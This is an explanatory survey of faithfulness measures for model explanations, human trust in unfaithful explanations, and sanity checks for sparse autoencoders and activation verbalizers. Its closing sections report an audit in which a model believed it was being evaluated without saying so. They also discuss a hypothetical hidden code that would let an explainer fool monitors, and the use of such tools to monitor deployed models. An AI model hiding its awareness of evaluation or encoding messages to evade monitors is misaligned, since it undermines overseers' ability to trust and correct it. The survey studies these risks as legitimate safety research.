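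The signs of the scores explain part of the failure. A pixel with a large negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking, even though it strongly affects the class score. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores made the basic maps slightly better than random choice.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad in these tests, both start from gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

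Whether the removed pixels are scattered or contiguous may affect the result more than it should. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing pixels to remove, neither of which used information about any network. With half of each bird photograph removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a single random rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, so removing random pixels is a weak control.

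Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of the test meant to correct for some of its biases. Some of these gains may be real, since blurring might sometimes make a noisy ranking more accurate. But the rectangles show that the shape of the removed region can produce a large gain by itself, so a good score is weak evidence that SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad is faithful.

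### A different network

Another problem with retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the original network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) treats the results as evidence more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

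The invented X-ray network shows how much these can differ. Suppose that the lungs alone would allow 95% accuracy and the hospital's marker alone 90%, but that the network uses only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker, and a new network trained without the marker learns to use the lungs and reaches 95%. If a map wrongly highlights the lungs, the new network is trained without them, uses the marker and reaches 90%. The unfaithful map gets the better score because it leads to lower accuracy after retraining.

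The same problem affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that retraining correctly exposed a bad ranking. However, all 16 features shared a noise term, so a model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel that noise.

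A smaller version makes this easier to see. Let the label be the sign of $z$, let $n$ be noise, and let the inputs be $x_1=z+n$, $x_2=n$ and $x_3=n$. One model that recovers $z$ is

$$f(x)=x_1-\tfrac12(x_2+x_3).$$

With $z=1$ and $n=-4$, the inputs are (−3, −4, −4) and the output is 1. Replacing $x_2$ with its average, 0, changes the output to −1, which is wrong, so this model does use $x_2$. But a retrained model can compute $x_1-x_3$ instead without losing accuracy, so remove-and-retrain would rate $x_2$ as unimportant, which is correct for the data but not for the original model.

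If the network isn't retrained after parts of the input are removed, its output may change because information is missing or because the altered input is unlike its training data. If it is retrained, the test measures a different network. The second problem seems worse for an engineer who has to debug one particular network, since carefully choosing the values that replace the removed parts can at least reduce the first.

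### Whether the measures agree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, and that one measure often ranks a method highest while another ranks it lowest. The separate faults of these measures would matter less if they all gave the same ranking.

Saifullah and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They applied 13 explanation methods to four document-reading models on eight datasets and computed rank correlations between the measures. Five measures correlated strongly, including sufficiency and the average drop in the model's score as the top inputs are removed. Faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of inputs and checks whether groups with higher total attribution scores cause larger drops, was also among the five. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the rest,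 at about 0.5 to 0.65.

Two measures, monotonicity and infidelity, showed no agreement with the others. Monotonicity could only be 0 or 1, and it was 0 most of the time. Infidelity changes the input by a random amount $I$ and checks how well the explanation's scores $\phi$ predict the change in the output:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

It was nearly identical for almost all methods. Neither measure distinguished the methods, so the lack of correlation between the two measures isn't evidence that they identify different methods as best.

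The strong agreement among the five measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all delete the same groups of inputs and use the same replacements. If a replacement causes damage, it can mislead all five in the same way. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues found most faithful overall, also scores inputs by replacing them and measuring how the output changes.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found less agreement with a measure built on another principle, which turns explanations into a predictor and tests how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. Across explanation methods for the same model and dataset, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity. Since lower infidelity is better, the positive correlation with infidelity means that methods that did better on one measure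 tended to do worse on the other. One reason may be that infidelity changed the inputs only slightly, while faithfulness correlation replaced 30% of them.

Faithfulness measures for explanations written in sentences also conflict. Yeo and colleagues compared three of them on six language models, using 100 examples from each task. On commonsense questions, the largest chat model ranked first, with a score of 59, on a test that adds a word to the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. It ranked last, with 15, on a test of whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation. It ranked second on the researchers' own test, which makes a similar comparison using the model's internal activations.

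Some faithfulness measures may not test anything about the model's decision. One part of a faithfulness score used in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the model write questions based on an explanation, then checks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. An explanation could easily pass this check even if it gives a false account of the decision.

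*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing a measure by its diagnosticity, the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that the measure $F$ ranks $u$ higher. It is hard to know which explanation is actually more faithful. Random explanations can serve as the less faithful ones, but a measure that recognizes random scores may still be unable to rank two serious methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to written explanations and finds that continuous scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones, which is consistent with the failure of monotonicity.

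### What an explanation claims

Two measures can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a model reads the review "superb, not boring" and gives it a probability of 0.90 of being favourable. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "not":

| Highlighted word | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
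| "not" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "not" highest, because removing it leaves "superb, boring", a much worse review. Sufficiency ranks "superb" highest, because that word is enough by itself to make the review positive. Both results are correct. The words interact, so the linearity assumption fails and no single ranking describes their importance.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They conclude that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified relation" between a model and an explanation. A highlighted word might mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to support the prediction, and the claim can't be checked until someone specifies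 which. On this view, researchers have to settle such disputes by deciding what the explanation is supposed to tell its user, rather than by finding the most accurate measure.

The rules for credit decisions narrow the choice of comparison but still allow more than one. US lenders who refuse a loan must state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors they considered. Official guidance lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who barely passed. For example, an applicant might get 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If those who barely passed averaged 25 and 40, the main reason is credit history. If all applicants averaged 45 on both, it is income. Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant needs to know which average the lender used.

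This account fits the dispute between "superb" and "not", but it doesn't justify a measure that is almost always 0 or one that rewards blurring. It also covers only measures that compare a model's outputs for different inputs. Such measures can show which parts of an input the output depends on, but not how the model uses them. Two models with the same outputs for every input would get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency for any given explanation, even if they computed those outputs differently. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter conception of faithfulness could require an explanation to match the model's internal computation.

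## How people judge explanations that may be unfaithful

An unfaithful explanation misleads only if someone believes it. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether people believe such explanations, because they seldom know which explanations are unfaithful. Most experiments instead measure whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions and broken models, which researchers can identify.

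### Rejecting a faulty model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts a model's faults by where they arise. Data faults are problems in the training set, such as wrong labels or a background that predicts the label. Model faults are damaged weights, such as a layer reset to random numbers by a programming error. Test-time faults arise when the model receives inputs unlike its training data.

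The researchers asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell, and gave a reason. The maps were made with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The researchers chose these methods partly because they had done comparatively well in randomization tests.

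| Faulty model | Kind of fault | How the testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from shuffled labels | Data | Rejected it, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong |
| Learned to recognize each breed by its background | Data | Were unsure, and some would have sold it |
| Had a random top layer | Model | Rejected it because the predicted breeds were wrong |
| Received breeds it had never learned | Test-time | Rejected it because the predicted breeds were wrong |

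The model that relied on backgrounds is the most informative case. In its training photographs, every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway, and the test photographs had the same backgrounds. The predicted breeds would therefore mostly have been right, so the maps were the main clue that something was wrong. Most testers said the map hadn't highlighted what they expected. Yet the median rating was 2 with gradient maps and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, the mean rating was slightly higher for this model (3.05) than for a sound one (2.81).

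The other three results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem. Anyone who sees a pug labelled "beagle" has a good reason to reject the model without a map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely on maps more in a task where they can't judge the labels themselves. Every tester saw maps, so the study can't show how much the maps added.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

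Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 in all. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs. Participants never saw the name of the predicted class, so they had to judge by the explanation.

In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right:

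| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and about 71% of those for right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the first figure to confirmation bias. However, part of the 60% may reflect a general tendency to say yes. The study had no group without explanations to compare against, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for its answers. The 11-point gap is more informative than the 60%, because a tendency to say yes would affect both figures.

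In the distinction task, participants could not simply accept every explanation, because they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same image and had to choose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

None of this shows that the explanations were unfaithful. If a network confuses two sparrows because it relies only on their beaks, a map that highlights the beak is both convincing and faithful.

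A faithful explanation might not have helped either. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heat map and predicts the class with the highest total, so the maps show exactly what decides the prediction. But because the maps for the leading classes looked too much alike, participants asked to pick the class BagNet had predicted for a bird chose correctly only 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

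### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who have training that online workers might lack. They gave each of 11 participants a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and one of two widely used tools that chart how much each input contributes to the prediction. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

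Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, and on average the participants found 2.5 of the six issues. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the jump at age 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues came closer to testing belief in false explanations in a survey of 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important input appeared as the most important. This group was as confident as people who saw the real charts that the explanations were reasonable, but less confident in the model. So they noticed that something was wrong but apparently blamed the model rather than the chart, a mistake that may lead an engineer to try to repair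 a model that works.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite this research as evidence that even experts trust the faithfulness of explanations too readily. It also shows that people sometimes misread faithful explanations. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% of those surveyed could accurately describe the score axis, and one of the two tools displays a model simple enough for its charts to be exact. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

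### Why better decisions don't prove faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights content words when a model's answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would improve people's decisions even though none of them faithfully explains the model's answer.

A simple calculation shows what such an improvement depends on. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$. A user accepts its right answers with probability $p$ and its wrong answers with probability $q$. After rejecting an answer, the user works the problem out alone and is right with probability $h$. The share of problems the user gets right is

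$$ap+h\,\big[a(1-p)+(1-a)(1-q)\big].$$

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the user alone is right 50% of the time. A user who accepts every answer will be right 70% of the time. In the imagined system, the user accepts every correct answer ($p=1$), rejects every wrong one ($q=0$), and answers alone after rejecting, which raises accuracy to 85%. With the average rates from HIVE's agreement task, $p=0.71$ and $q=0.60$, the user would be right about 66% of the time and would do better to accept everything.

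The formula doesn't describe how the model reached its answers. An explanation method can raise $p$ or lower $q$ just by producing explanations that look better when the model is right, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg rule out inferring faithfulness from user performance.

### When a useful signal is enough

The imagined system's users did make better decisions, which is a good defense of it if the only aim is to know when to trust an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg accept user performance as a measure of usefulness for such purposes. But a lamp that turned red whenever the model was probably wrong would help users just as much, without making false claims about words.

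In teaching, too, an explanation may not need to describe how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model what 5! equals. The model may have memorized the answer, but the calculation 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is more useful to the student. The explanation must still be mathematically correct, so being convincing isn't enough here either.

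People who must act on the reason for a prediction need more than a signal that it is wrong. An engineer who sees highlighted punctuation learns that an answer is wrong but not what to repair. A lender who has to tell an applicant why a loan was refused needs to know which factors led to the refusal. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the day of the week of the appointment but explains its prediction by blood counts and hormone levels. A doctor would find the explanation medically sensible and see no reason to question the prediction.

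A doctor who only wants to know whether to trust a prediction still takes a risk by relying on an unfaithful explanation. Convincing explanations may have happened to accompany correct predictions at one hospital but may not at the next, and the doctor can't tell from an unfaithful explanation when that pattern will fail.

Agarwal and colleagues consider faithfulness essential in medicine, finance and law, and plausibility more important in teaching and storytelling. An explanation's purpose seems a better guide than its field, because an engineer repairing a faulty tutoring program needs faithful explanations as much as a doctor does.

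### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce fluent explanations with almost any answer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training the models on human ratings in effect optimizes for plausibility, the danger Herman warned of in 2017.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as HIVE, measured the effect on 308 people. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model. The researchers decided in advance whether the model's answer would be right, then had ChatGPT write a paragraph arguing that the answer was correct. The paragraph therefore couldn't be a record of how a model had reached the answer.

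Without links to sources, adding the explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Agreement was lower, though, for the three wrong-answer explanations that contradicted themselves (69.7%) than for the consistent ones (83.3%).

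Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an engineering entrance exam that the participants, high-school graduates, mostly couldn't solve. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out reasoning before it answers, supplied the answers, half of them wrong. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards. Each group had 25 people, who judged eight answers each:

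| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

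The last column is the most direct evidence that people believe unfaithful explanations. Participants found the one-sided argument most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. They found R1's own reasoning text least helpful.

The figures from Palod and colleagues also don't support their conclusion that reasoning texts make people accept answers regardless of correctness. People accepted wrong answers just as often without the text as with it. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and arguments for and against lowered it by seven, but each figure is based on roughly 100 judgements, so either difference could easily be chance.

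Explanations don't always increase trust in wrong answers. In an experiment by Sun, people assessed factual claims with advice from an AI system and could compare its explanations with the evidence. They relied on wrong advice about equally with and without explanations, although those given explanations reported using them. Some said a mismatch between explanation and evidence had helped them spot errors. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues had no evidence to check against.

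A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to altered versions of a question. With the model's own explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People may also misread text that the model does use. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. For a given sentence, participants picked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

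One example shows why the task is so hard. Participants have to pick the earlier sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the one that mentions 60 meters, but deleting it changes nothing, since the problem also gives the distance. The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model continues differently without it. Levy and colleagues count a sentence as an influence only if deleting it alone changes what follows, so a fact that appears twice may not count even if the model uses it. Some of the participants' "wrong" choices could therefore have been sentences the model used.

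## Randomized comparisons for explanations of language models

Researchers have also applied the idea behind the weight randomization test to methods that explain what happens inside a language model. Many of these newer methods come with a score for the quality of their explanations. Researchers can compare that score with a randomized baseline, which is the score the method gets on a random model or with some of its own components randomized.

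Pure noise could pass the original test. Using a score prevents this, because a method must score higher on the trained model than on the random one, and noise would score equally badly on both.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by an activation, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead, meaning patterns across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation $x$ from a few directions $d_j$, which it picks from a large dictionary:

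$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder, on the left, computes how strongly each direction is present, and the decoder, on the right, adds the directions up. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps nearly all the $z_j$ at zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, then stands for one concept.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe them. It reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "days of the week". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. A high score means that the description fits the feature, but not that the model under study uses the feature.

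### Readable features in a random model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of those models. In one kind of copy, every weight matrix contained random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A second kind was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each token. A third used Pythia's weights from before training.

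They also needed a control on which the score should fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models did worse. Other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations, were often similar for trained and random models too.

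A random model can do this well because it still responds consistently to each token. If a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" predicts its activity perfectly, whether or not the model has learned anything about days. In the control, "Tuesday" is represented differently each time it appears, so no such feature can form.

Random layers can also preserve structure that was already in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

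$$Wx=(WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. ReLUs complicate this. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make the data sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

The description "the word Tuesday" is true of the random model, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions are unfaithful. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might correctly interpret a random model's simple computation. Yona and Greenfeld made much the same point about random networks that respond to a digit on a black background. However, the result means that a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

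The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens did separate trained models from random ones. This entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" and 1.95 for one that responds equally to all seven days of the week. In trained models, the average rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. High entropy isn't enough to show that a feature reflects something learned, because the control's features also had high entropy but fit no description. A feature is more likely to reflect something learned if it responds to many different tokens and a description still predicts where it responds.

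Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. As Heap and colleagues report, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result is consistent with the lower random scores in small Pythia models. To explain the second, Heap and colleagues suggest that a rare word often corresponds to a concept by itself, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data.

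### An autoencoder with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized the explainer:

| | Heap and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The language model | Part of the autoencoder |
| Trained | The autoencoder | The language model and the rest of the autoencoder |
| What a high baseline score means | The score doesn't require a model that has learned anything | The score doesn't require an autoencoder that has learned all its parts |

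The experiments mainly used Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature became active. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, allowed the directions to move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

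Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the trained autoencoders scored 0.72 on both. Sparse probing looks for the one feature that best indicates a given concept, such as a favourable review, and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces features of one word, such as "Paris", with features of another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

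These headline figures appear to come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction at the limit of 0.8 can be written as

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is a perpendicular direction that training chooses freely. Such a $d$ can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to $r$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still bring a direction very far towards a real feature.

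The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for a different design of autoencoder from the other two.)

Sparse probing gives the worst result. Features that respond to random patterns scored 0.65, when guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the above-chance score to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by chance.

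On causal editing, the trained autoencoder looks better relative to the frozen versions than the headline result suggests. The score averages two measures, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first and succeed completely on the second. The fully frozen versions improved on that score by roughly half as much as the trained autoencoder did.

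Only the frozen-encoder baseline is a real test of interpretability, because the score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

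An autoencoder can rebuild so much with so few correct features partly because common features account for much of the activity. In this experiment, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 300,000 to one in 16, and the most common 8% accounted for about 55% of all activity. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because when every feature was equally common, one design still rebuilt about 67% of the variance while recovering only three of 3,200 features. Another design recovered nearly all of them. Evidently, different dictionaries can rebuild the same data about equally well.

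Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that clearly beat the frozen versions would have better evidence in its favour.

### Descriptions written by a second model

Some newer methods describe an activation directly in words, without using a dictionary. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target model and describes it or answers questions about it. The risk is that its output reflects its own knowledge rather than the content of the activation. If it describes the target model as thinking of the dollar, the activation may encode the dollar, or it may encode only the United States, and the verbalizer may have added the currency from what it learned in training.

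Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt. Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of the whole text. As a comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies on six sets of factual questions that earlier studies had used:

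| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model serves the same purpose as the edge detector did for saliency maps. Its answers are as good as the verbalizers', even though it has no access to the network those answers are supposed to describe. These questions therefore can't show that the verbalizers drew anything from the activations beyond the text, though the result doesn't prove that they ignored the activations.

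The verbalizers could have recovered the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then asked questions about the reconstruction. The average accuracy was again 0.64.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies. In the first set, each person's country and tastes matched common associations with the name. In the second, they shuffled these attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the people and the attributes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first set, 3% in the second and never in the third. In the shuffled set, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original attributes, which suit the names, than with the ones the target model had learned.

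Then they reversed the experiment, so that the verbalizer had information about the invented people and the target model did not. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck might explain a score of 12% but hardly one of 45%.

The failures on the third set are less conclusive. The target model could answer questions about its invented people, but it may retrieve a fact only when asked for it, so the activations given to the verbalizer may have contained little to report. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on such activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment avoids this problem because the verbalizer reported facts the target model had never learned.

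Other studies find that the source of the activations does matter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of a model explain its features better than other models do. If only general knowledge counted, two models with the same general knowledge should do equally well. Li and colleagues reached accuracies of only 0.20 at most when the verbalizer came from a different model family. But *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains a small adapter for each target model, is competitive across families with strong methods in which each model explains itself. Its comparisons suggest that the factual evidence comes through the adapter.

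### Natural language autoencoders

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer without any correct answers. Their method adds a reconstructor, which has to recover the activation from the verbalizer's text alone:

$$h\;\to\;\text{text}\;\to\;\hat h,\qquad\text{with training to make } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 \text{ small.}$$

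Training rewards accurate recovery and does not explicitly reward faithful text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative as training went on. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" whenever the activation encodes suspicion of a test, and the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase back into the right activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description is false. Jacovi and Goldberg worried earlier about a similar code in models that select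 words, where the positions of the selected words could reveal the answer.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor seem unlikely to develop such a blatant code, because both start as copies of the target model and so begin with the ordinary meanings of words. A more realistic danger is that the texts get details wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these texts contain demonstrably false claims about what the target model has read, and that the rate of such claims does not fall with training.

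Two tools can also describe the same activation very differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these autoencoders with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Monitors were somewhat better at picking out the true account of an activation when they had the autoencoder's text than when they had the oracle's answer. The two texts shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could be true but incomplete, so the disagreement doesn't show which one to distrust.

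The best evidence that a verbalizer can report more than the text comes from a test that keeps the text fixed and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a verbalizer trained on the original model to three fine-tuned copies, each of which conceals a word. All three copies received the same instructions and user message. The verbalizer named the word each copy was concealing at 12% to 25% of the positions in this shared text. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text could not have distinguished the copies. The test resembles the weight randomization test, but the change to the weights is small and its correct description is known.

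Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make the descriptions easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, they first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. Comparing the reconstruction with the source text should expose anything invented. But if the answers depend only on the reconstruction, they may add little for someone who already has the source text.

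In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. Running the target model on a passage shows whether it does. By this check, the method activated 89% of held-out autoencoder features. The check shows which passages activate a direction, but a person still has to work out what they have in common and what the model does with the direction.

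Anthropic relies on such tools despite these doubts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now bases monitors of deployed models on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team's caution is reasonable given the evidence from Li and colleagues and the tests with concealed words. A description can give investigators a lead to confirm in another way, as in the audit of Opus 4.6.

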